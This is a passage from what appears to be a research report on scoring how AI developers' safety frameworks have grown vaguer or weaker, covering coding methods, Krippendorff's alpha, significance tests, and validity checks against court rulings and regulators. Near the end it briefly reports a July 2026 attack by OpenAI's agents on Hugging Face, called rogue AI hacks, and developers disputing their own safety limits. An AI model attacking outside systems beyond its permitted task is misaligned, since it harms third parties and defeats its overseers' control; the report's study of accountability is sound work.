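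| Trigger | Figure or event that leaves little to interpret | Condition with a fixed reference point | Condition in general terms | None stated |
| Action | Specific act | Type of act, with some choice | Goal, with the means left open | Impossible to tell |
| Deadline | Date, period or stage, such as "before release" | Implied by the trigger | "Promptly" or similar | None stated |
| Strength | "Must", "will", "commit to" or a present-tense practice | "Intend to", "aim to", "expect to" | "May", "could", "consider" | "Recommend", "encourage" |
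| Limits on discretion | No exception | Exception that outsiders could check | Exception that the developer judges | Free not to act |

A few rules make the scores more consistent:

- A commitment that always applies scores 3 for its trigger. If it bans something, the deadline stays blank.
- "May" always scores 0 for limits on discretion, because the developer is free not to act whatever the rest of the sentence says.
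- Discretion to do more than the commitment requires does not lower the score.
- If a component now demands less, the grader writes this next to the score. Microsoft's change from six months to twelve scores 3 for deadline both times, with the note "less often".
- The grader also records whether anyone outside the company has authority to interpret the commitment.

Exceptions need the most care to grade. Many arms control treaties let a country withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. Only the country judges whether this has happened, so the clause would score 1. The European Convention on Human Rights also allows exceptions, but it defines them quite precisely and a court supervises their use, so they would score 2.

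Safety frameworks contain both conditions that outsiders can check and conditions that depend on the company's own judgment. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capabilities without comparable safeguards. Outsiders could at least check whether the other developer had released such a system, so this condition scores 2. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy says that if the company is in the lead, it will delay development as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". This condition scores 1 because it depends on what the company believes, although the verb "will" scores 3 for strength.

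### What each test pair lost

The table shows the scores for the earlier and later wording of each pair. The pause pair's scores cover only the headline sentences.

| Component | Threshold pair | Safety-case pair | Pause pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | – | 1 to 1 | 2 to 2 |
| Trigger | 2 to 1, narrower | 1 to 1 | 2 to 2, narrower |
| Action | – | 2 to 2 | 2 to 1 |
| Deadline | – | 0 to 0 | 2 to 1 |
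| Strength | – | 3 to 1 | 3 to 3 |
| Limits on discretion | – | 3 to 0 | 3 to 3 |

The threshold pair is a definition, so it supplies only a trigger. The other scores would come from the commitments that depend on it. The trigger lost a point because Google removed the fixed baseline. A grader who read "2x" as a real limit rather than an example might have given the earlier version a 3. The note "narrower" refers to the removal of "can".

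In the safety-case pair, the new wording scores lower on strength and limits on discretion but the same on precision. This fits the earlier judgement that it is weaker but hardly vaguer. In version 3.1, Google dropped "if deemed necessary" but kept "may", so the score for discretion stays at 0. A count of qualifying phrases would fall by one, wrongly suggesting an improvement.

In the pause pair, a goal of "acceptable" risk replaced the action of pausing or delaying, and the deadline changed from "whenever", which implies immediately, to "promptly". The trigger is about as clear as before but covers fewer situations.

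Including the paragraphs below the 2024 headline changes two of the pause pair's scores. The score for action returns to 2, because Anthropic specified the kinds of measures it would take. The score for limits on discretion falls to 1, because two of Anthropic's own officers judged whether a substitute for the required safeguards was good enough. Before grading, a researcher should therefore decide how much surrounding text to include, and apply that decision to both versions.

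Adding up the six scores would be a mistake. Google's safety-case pair would lose five points and the headline of Anthropic's pause pair only two, although Anthropic gave up far more. The word "may" lowers two scores at once, and the narrower trigger in the pause pair lowers none. It is better to report how many commitments lost points on each component, and to list separately those that now cover fewer cases or require less.

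## Coding a small set of documents by hand

Two people could fill in this grading sheet for every commitment in every framework, but not for the 75,991 annual reports that Dyer and colleagues scored. Accounting researchers can use crude measures because they have so many documents. A program that miscounts a few names in each report will still detect a trend, provided its mistakes don't also rise or fall over time. With only nineteen pairs of framework versions, the same mistakes could hide a trend or create one.

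Researchers can read a small set of documents closely, but other people find their judgements hard to check. Benoit, Conway and colleagues (2016) note in *Crowd-sourced Text Analysis* that researchers generally regard expert interpretation as the most valid way to turn texts into data, but that it is hard to replicate or test for reliability. The usual remedy is to have at least two people follow a written procedure independently.

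### The unit and the codebook

The researcher first has to decide what counts as one item, a step called unitising. Suppose a developer promises to test its models for biological, chemical and cyber risks before release, and the next version of the document drops "before release". That is one change if the sentence is one commitment, and three if each risk counts separately. To test how much this matters, Zhu grouped 392 changes by section into 170 units. The share that developers' own accounts of their revisions did not identify fell from 64% to 49%.

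Zhu's main unit is the commitment, a statement in which the developer binds itself to a practice at any strength. Across twelve pairs of versions, Zhu traced 710 of them, including those that appear in only one version. Each one receives one of six outcomes: retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated or added. A change is material if it affects at least one of six dimensions:

| Dimension | Example |
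|---|---|
| Scope | Meta's framework stops covering models that only match the most capable ones |
| Threshold or trigger | Google drops the fixed baseline in the threshold pair |
| Actor | xAI no longer commits to having outsiders test its safeguards |
| Obligation strength | "Will" becomes "may" in the safety-case pair |
| Disclosure scope | A developer publishes a summary of its test results instead of the full results (invented) |
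| Consequence | Meta's "will not release" gains an exception |

For obligation strength, Zhu uses the same ladder, from "must" through "may" to "recommend", as the grading sheet.

One of Zhu's rules slightly raises the share of changes counted as weakenings. If a commitment becomes stronger in one respect and weaker in another, Zhu codes it as weakened and adds a flag. Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 54 carry the flag, and leaving them out lowers the share from 75% to 70%. A separate "mixed" outcome would avoid the problem.

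The six dimensions do not include vagueness. Removing a threshold's baseline and doubling the threshold both count as changes of threshold, although only the first makes it vaguer. A study of vagueness could use Zhu's method of tracing commitments but would need to add the precision scores from the grading sheet.

The researcher should finish and date the codebook before the main coding starts, and not change it after that. A rule written during coding to settle an awkward case may favour the result the researcher expects, even unintentionally. Zhu froze the codebook only after the first round of coding, which had raised six questions that the original version did not answer. It would have been safer to find those questions by testing the codebook on other documents, which could have included some of the seven pairs, out of nineteen, that Zhu left out of the main study.

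### Choosing the coders and hiding the company

In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, Krippendorff sets out conditions for meaningful evidence of reliability. Coders should work only from the same written instructions, without discussing the task with each other. Their qualifications should be common enough that other people could replace them, and the researcher should record any training so that someone else can repeat it. Coders who are close acquaintances, have a stake in the result or settle doubtful cases by consensus will agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that strangers could reproduce the codes.

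Coders for safety frameworks should understand the technical terms but neither work for a developer nor campaign about one. They can practise on the trial documents and ask questions, as long as the answers go into the codebook.

Coders should not know which company wrote a text. *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts* (Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer, 2017) gave ten coders 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos, with party names attached at random. Coders judged the same statements more favourable to immigration when they carried the Green Party's name. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024) reports that this label made a "positive" code 22 percentage points more likely. A far-right party's name had the opposite effect, and the names of mainstream parties had no effect. The original study also suggests that coders relied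 on the label when a statement was ambiguous, so this bias is a particular danger in a study of vague commitments.

Replacing human coders with language models doesn't remove this bias. Vallejo Vera and Driggers repeated the experiment with four models from OpenAI and Meta. In a comparable analysis, the Green label raised the chance of a "positive" code by about 46 percentage points, and the mainstream parties' names also affected the coding. These models are now old, but the result is another reason to hide company names from models as well as from human coders.

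Someone other than the coders should therefore prepare texts A and B, hiding names, dates and version order as they would for a language model. Coders can mark a commitment that appears in only one text as "only in A" or "only in B", and the researcher can work out afterwards whether the developer added or removed it. Coders who know the field will still recognise some passages. If they note which ones, the researcher can check whether they coded those passages differently.

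Two coders should then code every commitment. *Coder reliability and misclassification in the human coding of party manifestos* (Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit, 2012) points out that even in a widely used database of party positions, nearly every manifesto was coded only once, by a single coder.

### Working out Krippendorff's alpha

Suppose two coders grade 20 commitments as vague or precise. They agree that five are vague and twelve are precise, and they disagree about three. Their raw agreement is 17 out of 20, or 85%, but they would have agreed on some commitments by chance. Krippendorff's alpha allows for this:

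alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

1. The coders disagree about 3 of the 20 commitments, so the observed disagreement is 0.15.
2. Together they gave 40 grades. Thirteen are "vague" (two for each of the five agreed cases and one for each of the three disputed ones), and the other 27 are "precise".
3. The expected disagreement is the chance that two grades drawn at random from the 40 are different, which is 2 × (13/40) × (27/39), or 0.45.
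4. Alpha is 1 − 0.15/0.45, or 0.667.

The shortcut for two coders and two categories in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives the same answer: 1 − (39 × 3)/(13 × 27).

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. According to *K-Alpha Calculator* (Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori, 2024), which introduces a free online tool for calculating alpha, Krippendorff treats 0.80 as satisfactory and about 0.67 as the lowest value that supports even tentative conclusions. The two coders in the example are right at that minimum.

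*Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) rejects raw agreement because it has no meaningful zero point. The table shows how the two measures can differ.

| Both say vague | Both say precise | Disagree | Raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 3 | 85% | 0.67 |
| 1 | 16 | 3 | 85% | 0.33 |
| 5 | 13 | 2 | 90% | 0.77 |
| 5 | 11 | 4 | 80% | 0.57 |

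In the second row, raw agreement is still 85%, but alpha is only half as high because almost every grade is "precise". Two careless coders who nearly always chose "precise" would also agree most of the time. The last two rows show how much one commitment matters when there are only 20.

A study should therefore report an interval for alpha. Hayes and Krippendorff compute one with a bootstrap, which recalculates alpha for thousands of random resamples of the data. For the 20 commitments in the example, the 95% interval would run from roughly 0.3 to 1. The interval would be much narrower if both coders graded every commitment in the frameworks rather than a small sample.

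Most scores in the grading sheet run from 0 to 3, so they need the version of alpha for ordered categories, which treats a 3 against a 0 as a bigger disagreement than a 3 against a 2. In Hayes and Krippendorff's example, five people rated newspaper articles on a four-point scale, and alpha was 0.76 when calculated with the order taken into account and 0.48 without it. Each component of the sheet needs its own alpha, because coders may agree about deadlines but disagree about triggers.

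A high alpha means that coders gave similar grades, not that the commitments are clear. Two coders who both grade "acceptable levels" as vague agree perfectly. The vagueness would show up as disagreement about which acts would break the commitment.

### Settling disagreements

After calculating alpha, the researcher should settle the disagreements by a rule written in advance. For example, a third person, who also doesn't know the company, could choose between the two codes and record which part of the codebook they relied on. If no part of the codebook settles the disagreement, the commitment stays in the results as disputed. In the example of 20 commitments, between 25% and 40% would then be vague, depending on how the three disputed ones are counted.

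Grimmer, King and Superti (2015) argue in *The Unreliability of Measures of Intercoder Reliability* that only near-perfect agreement makes it safe to ignore the remaining errors, though many researchers ignore them once the reliability score is good. Coders can agree and both be wrong, and averaging their results may not help. In one of the paper's examples, 70% of documents truly belong to a category. One coder is right 80% of the time and the other 90%, and they put 62% and 66% of the documents in it. Both figures, and therefore their average, are too low because most documents belong in the category, so the coders wrongly exclude more than they wrongly include.

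Coding errors can exaggerate change in a safety framework in the same way. Suppose a developer has changed 10 of 100 commitments, and a coder is right 90% of the time. The coder will correctly mark 9 of the 10 changes but also wrongly mark 9 of the 90 unchanged commitments, giving 18 apparent changes, nearly twice the true number. Someone should therefore reread every commitment that either coder marks as changed.

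### What nine out of twelve can show

Even perfect coding leaves the question of how much a few revisions can show. In nine of the twelve pairs that Zhu traced, most of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. If each pair were equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, the chance of nine or more would be:

(220 + 66 + 12 + 1) / 4,096 = 0.073

The numbers in brackets are how many ways there are to get nine, ten, eleven and twelve heads in twelve tosses. This one-sided sign test is appropriate only if the researcher predicted the direction beforehand. Otherwise, the p-value doubles to about 0.15. Neither p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

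That standard shouldn't matter much here. Zhu separately traced one more pair, versions 3.0 and 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, in which all four material changes to existing commitments weakened them. Including it would make the count ten out of thirteen and lower the one-sided p-value to 0.046. The test also counts an xAI revision with one material change the same as an Anthropic revision with 60. As Zhu points out, no theory predicts that developers loosen and tighten their commitments equally often, so a coin toss is an arbitrary comparison.

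An interval is more informative than a test, but the usual formula works badly for small numbers. For nine out of twelve, it gives a range of 51% to 99%, which seems to rule out an even split. For twelve out of twelve, it gives 100% to 100%, as if twelve cases could settle the matter. Zhu uses the Wilson interval instead:

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

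Here p is the observed share, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For nine cases out of twelve, the interval is 47% to 91%, which includes 50%. For twelve out of twelve, it is 76% to 100%.

Zhu's intervals describe how much the share of revisions that weakened commitments might have differed if the same process had produced another set of revisions. They differ from an opinion poll's margin of error, which exists because the pollster interviewed only some of the voters. A researcher who has read every revision knows the share exactly, apart from any coding errors. The intervals make sense only if the process that produced the revisions is fairly stable, which is doubtful for companies whose products, competitors and legal duties have changed so quickly.

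The pairs are not independent either. Four of the twelve come from xAI, two each from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one each from four other developers. Revisions by the same company may share authors and aims. A simple remedy is to pool each developer's changes and count each developer once. Weakenings are then in the majority at six of the seven developers, and the one-sided sign test gives a p-value of 8/128, or about 0.06. This still treats the developers as independent, although they can read each other's frameworks and are subject to some of the same laws.

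Counting individual changes instead of pairs makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because a single decision to loosen a policy can alter dozens of commitments. If 300 changes fall into twelve revisions of 25 each, and changes in the same revision have a correlation of 0.2, they carry about as much information as 52 independent changes (300 / (1 + 24 × 0.2)).

To allow for this clustering, Zhu used a permutation test to compare different kinds of changelog. Three of the eight revisions came with a general description and five with an itemised list. There are 56 ways to choose which three revisions are labelled "general", and 13% of them produced a gap at least as large as the observed one, so that gap could easily be due to chance.

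### How reliable Zhu's coding is

A system based on Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding under Zhu's instructions. For each of the 710 codes, it recorded the wording from both versions and a reason. A program then checked the quotations against the source texts. Zhu reviewed 244 of the codes individually and accepted the other 466 after checking 45 of them and changing one.

That check used a sample, so a confidence interval has its ordinary meaning if Zhu chose the 45 rows at random. One error in 45 is an error rate of 2%, but the Wilson interval runs from 0.4% to 12%, or about two to 54 of the 466 rows. Zhu found more errors after having the same model repeat the whole task three times. At least one of these runs disagreed with the existing code on 249 rows, so Zhu re-examined all 249, had new runs of the model code them without seeing the earlier codes, and reviewed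 the differences. This changed 43 codes for how a commitment had changed and 125 for whether the developer had announced the change. Of those 125 codes, 84 went from "silent" to "partially announced", which made the developers look more open.

The table gives the alphas. The last column covers only changes for which the coder had a real choice between "announced", "partially announced" and "silent".

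| Comparison | Was the change material? | How did the commitment change? | Did the developer announce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three repeat runs, with each other | 0.92–0.94 | 0.90–0.91 | 0.76–0.80 |
| New runs on the 249 disputed rows, with Zhu's re-examined codes | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Two other Claude models on 50 rows, with Zhu's codes | 0.94 and 1.00 | 0.92 and 0.92 | 0.59 and 0.60 |

Raw agreement was 93%, but alpha was only 0.43. Almost all of the disputed rows were material changes, so alpha was low for the same reason as in the second row of the earlier table.

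A more serious weakness is that Zhu's codes for whether developers announced changes are less dependable than the codes for how commitments changed. Alpha was below the 0.667 floor for the two other models, and the intervals are wide (0.30 to 0.82 for the first model) because only 33 rows had the three-way choice. Most disagreements were about whether a change was fully or only partially announced. Raw agreement was 94% on whether a change was silent, but alpha was only 0.64 and 0.72.

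Even the high figures show only that Claude models apply the codebook consistently. In Vallejo Vera and Driggers's experiment, agreement between repeat runs of one model was mostly above 0.8, but agreement between different models averaged only about 0.61, and no model averaged more than 0.56 with the human coders. Newer models may do better, but using only one company's models leaves any bias they share undetected. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is also the developer with the most versions in the collection.

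Zhu says the study's most important limitation is that it had no human coder independent of the author. Zhu wrote the codebook, had a hypothesis and decided the disputed cases, and Krippendorff warns about this kind of stake in the outcome. Zhu has published the 50-row sample with its instructions, so other people can code it, which would take each person about eight hours at ten minutes a row.

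## Checking a score against courts, regulators and later conduct

Even if strangers coded Zhu's sample and gave the same answers, they would show only that the codebook is reliable. A score also has to be valid, meaning that it measures the property it is supposed to measure. Researchers usually check this in four ways:

| Check | What a score of vagueness should do |
|---|---|
| Content validity | Cover every way a commitment can be vague, including its trigger, its deadline and who must act |
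| Convergent validity | Agree with other measures of vagueness |
| Discriminant validity | Differ from measures of other properties, such as length and weakness |
| Predictive validity | Predict what vagueness should cause, such as disputes over whether a developer kept its word |

A score can pass one check and fail another. Following the political scientists Adcock and Collier, Zhu applies the content check to the six dimensions of a material change. Each dimension corresponds to a way the same commitment could bind differently. This supports using the dimensions to measure change, but not to measure vagueness.

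### What share prices can show

Accounting researchers have relied mostly on predictive evidence, often using share prices as the outcome. Hope, Hu and Lu, for example, found that investors reacted more strongly to specific risk factors. But a share price moves when investors learn something new about a company's value, and new information need not be precise. "We will close our Ohio factory on 1 March" may move the price when the company first announces it but not when the company repeats it, although the sentence is equally precise both times. "Regulators have raised serious concerns about our main product" is vague, but it could make the shares plunge.

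Filzen, McBrayer and Shannon (2023), in *Risk Factor Disclosures*, found that companies that updated their risk factors in a quarterly report had lower abnormal returns afterwards than companies that did not. The market had therefore not fully reacted when the reports came out. The delay came mainly from updates that were important but less specific about how the risk would affect the business, and analysts underreacted to the same updates. A small immediate reaction could therefore mean that an update was trivial, or that it was important but vague.

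Share prices would be an even worse test for safety frameworks. Investors might welcome a vaguer commitment because it leaves the developer freer to release products.

### What judges and the SEC accepted

Courts and regulators seem to offer a better test, because they read a company's wording and decide whether it is good enough. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (Cazier, McMullin and Treu, 2021) compares such decisions with text scores. A 2018 working-paper version gives the details.

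A 1995 US law gives companies some protection from shareholder lawsuits over forecasts that turn out to be wrong, if they published "meaningful" warnings with the forecasts. The congressional report on the law said boilerplate warnings would not qualify, and the SEC tells companies to keep risk factors concise and specific. If judges and officials followed this guidance, long, generic risk sections should fare worse.

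The researchers first read 409 court opinions. Judges found the warnings adequate in 264 cases and inadequate in 145. Those who ruled against a company criticised its warnings as vague or boilerplate 35 times, but objected more often that the company had left out a material risk (51 times) or important facts (46 times). Judges who ruled for the company mentioned the length of its warnings (30 times) and their similarity to wording that earlier courts had accepted (13 times). One judge noted approvingly that Motorola's risk factors extended "beyond eight pages".

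The researchers then scored the risk-factor sections in 144 of the more recent lawsuits for length, specificity and standardisation. Length was the number of words and specificity was the usual seven-category count of names and numbers, each relative to the company's most similar competitor. Standardisation was the share of words in sentences that relied on three-word phrases common in the industry. The researchers applied the same scores to about 33,700 annual reports, of which roughly 1,600 had drawn an SEC comment letter about risk factors. The table shows the results of analysing all three scores together, controlling for the topics of the risk factors.

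| Property of the risk section | Chance that a judge ruled it inadequate | Chance of an SEC comment letter |
|---|---|---|
| Longer | Lower, but the evidence is weak | No clear link |
| Less specific | Lower | No clear link |
| More standardised | No clear link | Lower |

Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile for lack of specificity lowered the estimated chance of an "inadequate" ruling by 13.7 percentage points. The same move for length lowered it by 7.6 points. The specificity result came mainly from names of people, organisations and places rather than numbers and dates.

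The SEC result was much smaller. The same change in standardisation lowered the chance of a letter by about half a percentage point, compared with an overall rate of about 5%. In a sample of 200 letters, the most common request was for more specific information, yet less specific sections were no more likely to receive a letter. The researchers suggest that SEC staff, who specialise by industry, judge a company's text against its competitors'. They support this with the finding that similarity to companies in general had no clear link with receiving a letter.

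The specificity score did predict judges' rulings, but companies did better when their warnings gave fewer details. One likely reason is that courts ask whether a warning covered what went wrong, and "We depend on our suppliers" covers more possible failures than "We depend on Acme's plant in Nevada". A favourable ruling is therefore not evidence that a warning is precise. The researchers also caution that the link may not be causal, because companies with generic warnings may have had better disclosures in other respects. In the published version, they add that competitors borrow a company's wording more often after a court accepts it, so rulings also influence later scores.

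The study also casts doubt on whether low specificity and standardisation measure the same thing. Earlier researchers had used both to measure boilerplate, but the correlation between them was only 0.22.

### Measures that came apart in Japan

The measures were even less closely related when Aikawa and Yoshida followed the same companies over time. Their study of Japan's 2019 disclosure reform covers 1,977 listed companies over the financial years 2015 to 2024. They compared each company's average scores for the four years before 2019 with those for the five years after it, leaving out 2019 because companies were still adjusting. The last column gives the change in standard deviations.

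| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length (logarithm of characters) | 7.655 | 8.145 | +0.69 |
| Stickiness | 0.957 | 0.922 | −0.66 |
| Relevance to strategy | 0.213 | 0.268 | +0.45 |
| Readability | 7.946 | 7.766 | −0.24 |
| Specificity | 0.055 | 0.049 | −0.13 |
| Boilerplate | 0.329 | 0.328 | −0.01 |

Relevance measures how closely the vocabulary of the risk section matches that of the section on management strategy, one of the reform's aims.

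After the reform, stickiness fell because companies rewrote more of their text, but specificity also fell slightly and boilerplate did not change. A researcher who used only one of these measures could therefore conclude that the reform had worked, had made disclosure slightly worse or had made no difference. In American annual reports, by contrast, all three measures had worsened.

Aikawa and Yoshida also calculated the correlations between changes in the measures. Companies that became more specific did not tend to use less boilerplate (the correlation was 0.03). The correlation between stickiness and boilerplate was also 0.03. The strongest correlation was between length and relevance, at 0.37.

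Averages can also mislead about how two measures are related. Average length rose and average specificity fell, but this doesn't show that the added text diluted the details. Companies that added more text tended to do slightly better on specificity, with a correlation of 0.18 between the two changes. The fall in average specificity was steepest among the most detailed disclosures.

Aikawa and Yoshida found that specificity fell whichever categories of names and numbers they counted. That makes the decline more credible, but the counts all use the same basic method, so their agreement is weak evidence that the score measures precision. The years after the reform also overlap with the pandemic, although the sharp changes in length and stickiness had already begun in 2019.

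If measures capture different properties, they can diverge without being faulty. It would be a mistake to use one in place of another or to average them into a single "quality" score.

### Whether AI developers kept their promises

For AI developers, the most relevant outcome seems to be whether they do what they promised. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether sixteen companies had kept the eight commitments they made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence that each company had met them by the end of 2024.

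Companies scored 53% on average, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The average for securing model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. (The 17% is from the abstract. The results section gives 22.9%, but the company scores described there fit 17%.) The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated audio and images, partly because companies that made no audio or image models received full marks.

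Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363, or 75.6%. If each awarded a point about 53% of the time, as in the final scores, Krippendorff's alpha would be about 0.51, below the usual minimum of 0.667. Wang and colleagues name ambiguous wording as a core source of the disagreements, along with differences in how much detail companies published.

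Some of the companies' commitments were worded very broadly, such as "protecting children". Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for working with two child-protection organisations, although they note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. But only two of the sixteen companies received the point for "empowering trust and safety teams", for which the researchers looked for evidence of resources or authority. The score for a vague promise therefore depends heavily on the standard the checker chooses.

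Checks on safety frameworks are harder to find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes this to the frameworks' newness, the scarcity of public information and the lack of standardised external audits. The Midas Project, a watchdog non-profit, has documented individual disputes, several of which Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes:

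- **xAI** set a limit of 50% for dishonesty on the MASK test. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.
- **OpenAI** released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 with a "High" rating for cybersecurity. Critics believed that this rating required safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and said that the safeguards were required only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.
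- **Google** promised new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". An updated version of its Deep Think system scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that its evaluations of the older model applied, then added that it had done further ones.

A dispute about OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework could reach a court. In it, OpenAI said it would assess each new model in four risk categories and assign it a tier in each. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project alleges OpenAI broke SB 53 at least three times by releasing models without publishing these tiers. OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies.

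Court rulings on frameworks may remain too rare to test a measure. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that it is still unclear what counts as a violation of SB 53. According to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, the law did not cover the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California has sued OpenAI over the attack, but the caption of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. The complaint does allege that OpenAI failed to comply with its internal policies, so a judge may eventually have to interpret some of them.

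### Why vague promises can look well kept

Even a large set of checks would be a misleading test, because vagueness affects whether a checker can find a breach. Suppose two developers act identically in 20 situations. The first made a precise promise about each, and a checker finds that it kept 12 and broke eight, a record of 60%. The second made vaguer promises, and the checker can confirm only that it kept eight and broke two, a record of 80% on the ten that could be settled.

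The second developer's record is 90% if the checker counts a promise as kept unless there is clear evidence of a breach, but 40% if the checker requires clear evidence that the developer kept it. A researcher who compared these records with a vagueness score could therefore find that vague promises are associated with either good or bad conduct, depending on the checker's rule.

It is better to report kept, broken and unclear promises separately. A high share of unclear ones may indicate vague wording, but it may also mean that the developer published too little for anyone to check a clear promise. Audits would help when too little is published, but they wouldn't fix undemanding wording. Gallagher expects Anthropic would probably pass an audit against its Frontier Compliance Framework, because she believes the company designed it to be easy to pass.

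### A direct test with hypothetical cases

Hypothetical cases remove the problem of missing evidence, because the researcher supplies all the facts. They also apply the definition of vagueness directly, by showing whether informed readers agree about which acts would break a commitment. The test has four steps:

1. For each matched pair of commitments, someone who has not seen the text scores writes several short cases that state exactly what the developer did. Some should be clear and others close to the line, and the same cases should serve for both versions.
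2. The researcher divides informed readers, such as lawyers and people who test AI models, into two groups at random. Each group sees only one version, without the date or the developer's name.
3. Each reader answers alone whether the developer broke the commitment, yes or no. A "can't tell" option would cause trouble, because ten readers who all chose it would appear to agree perfectly about a commitment that none of them could apply.
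4. For each case, the researcher calculates the share of all possible pairs of readers who gave different answers, then averages the shares across the cases.

If b of n readers say that the developer broke the commitment, the disagreement for that case is:

disagreement = 2 × b × (n − b) / (n × (n − 1))

Suppose a developer has promised, "We will repeat our safety tests every six months," and is considering three revisions. Ten readers judge whether the developer has broken its promise under each wording if 3, 5, 8 or 14 months have passed since its last tests. The table shows how many say it has, using invented numbers.

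| Wording | 3 months | 5 months | 8 months | 14 months | Average disagreement | Share of "broken" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "will … every six months" | 0 | 0 | 9 | 10 | 5% | 48% |
| "will … regularly" | 0 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 28% | 40% |
| "will … every twelve months" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0% | 25% |
| "may … every six months" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

For "regularly", the readers split evenly over the 8-month case, so the disagreement is 2 × 5 × 5 / (10 × 9), or 56%. Disagreement in the four cases is 0%, 36%, 56% and 20%, which averages 28%.

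Disagreement among readers measures vagueness, and the share of "broken" answers shows how much the commitment requires. On this test, the twelve-month and "may" versions are both weaker than the original but no vaguer. The 5% in the first row comes from one reader's unusual answer, which could be a mistake, so small differences mean little.

Researchers can then judge a text score against these results. In this example the specificity score does well, because the count of details falls only when "regularly" replaces "every six months". A count of weak modal verbs does badly, because it rises only for "may". A real test would need dozens of commitments. A valid vagueness score should rank them roughly by how much readers disagree, and should not simply follow the share of "broken" answers.

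The choice of cases matters a great deal, because readers would probably agree even about "regularly" if the only gaps were one month and five years. For the threshold pair, readers would judge whether a model has crossed the threshold. A useful case would be a model that has doubled the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress but raised the 2025 rate by only a third, because the later wording doesn't include a baseline.

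Real disputes can also supply cases. xAI's limit on dishonesty contained an exact figure, yet people still disagreed about whether it applied to a coding model. A case about a coding model that scores 71.9% would reveal that problem, which a count of numbers would miss.

The work is manageable for a single revision. With four cases for each of the 33 commitments in version 2.0 of Google's framework, each reader would give 132 answers. At a minute per answer, each reader in the two groups of ten would need a little over two hours.

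## What happens when companies write to the score

Researchers would learn less from the hypothetical cases in that test if a developer saw them before writing its framework. Word lists, formulas and grading prompts have the same weakness. Once a score matters, companies can learn what raises it and change their text accordingly, a problem economists call Goodhart's law.

### How companies wrote for machine readers

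*How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether companies write differently when they expect computers to read their filings. The researchers used the SEC's download records to find internet addresses that fetched filings in batches too large for people to read. Because these records ended in 2017, the researchers also used investors' job advertisements to judge which investors had AI expertise, and estimated how much of each company those investors owned. A third measure was the supply of IT graduates in the states where a company's investors were headquartered.

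Companies that expected more machine readers made their filings easier for programs to process. A one-standard-deviation rise in expected machine downloads was associated with a rise of 0.24 standard deviations in machine readability. Other downloads had no meaningful link with machine readability. This adaptation is harmless and helps anyone who has to extract text from filings.

Loughran and McDonald published their list of negative financial words in 2011, and many investors' programs came to use it. In their main test, Cao and colleagues compared word choice between the third of companies with the most machine downloads and the third with the fewest. Up to 2010, the two groups followed similar trends in their use of words on the new list, relative to negative words in the older Harvard dictionary. After 2011, the companies with the most machine downloads used fewer words from the new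 list, but their use of the Harvard words did not change in the same way.

If these companies had just had better news, both kinds of negative word should have become rarer. The comparison is imperfect because companies also use many of the Harvard words, such as "tax", in good years. The publication date is also an imprecise cutoff, because Loughran and McDonald had posted a draft in January 2009.

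A second test supports the finding. In 2018 Google released BERT, a language model that can be used to measure the tone of a passage from its context. After the release, negative sentiment as measured by BERT fell more at companies with more AI-equipped investors. Companies therefore seem to have adapted their writing to BERT, even though it doesn't rely on a list of words they could avoid.

Companies that would soon need outside financing cut more of the listed negative words, and those at greater risk of lawsuits cut fewer. Some executives also changed how they spoke. Luke Ellis, chief executive of the investment firm Man Group, had coaching to avoid words that algorithms might pick up.

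*How to Talk When a Machine is Listening*, a summary of the study on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, adds that companies with more machine readers also became more averse to words on the other Loughran-McDonald lists, including uncertainty words and weak and strong modals. A fall in the number of "mays" in annual reports since 2011 is therefore weak evidence that companies have become more definite.

### When officials adopt a text score

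Many US states set a minimum Flesch Reading Ease score for insurance policies. *Readability Requirements* (2025), a chart from the association of state insurance regulators (NAIC), lists minimums of 40 in Arkansas, 45 in Connecticut and 50 for car and health policies in Colorado. Alabama, Idaho and Illinois have no such rule.

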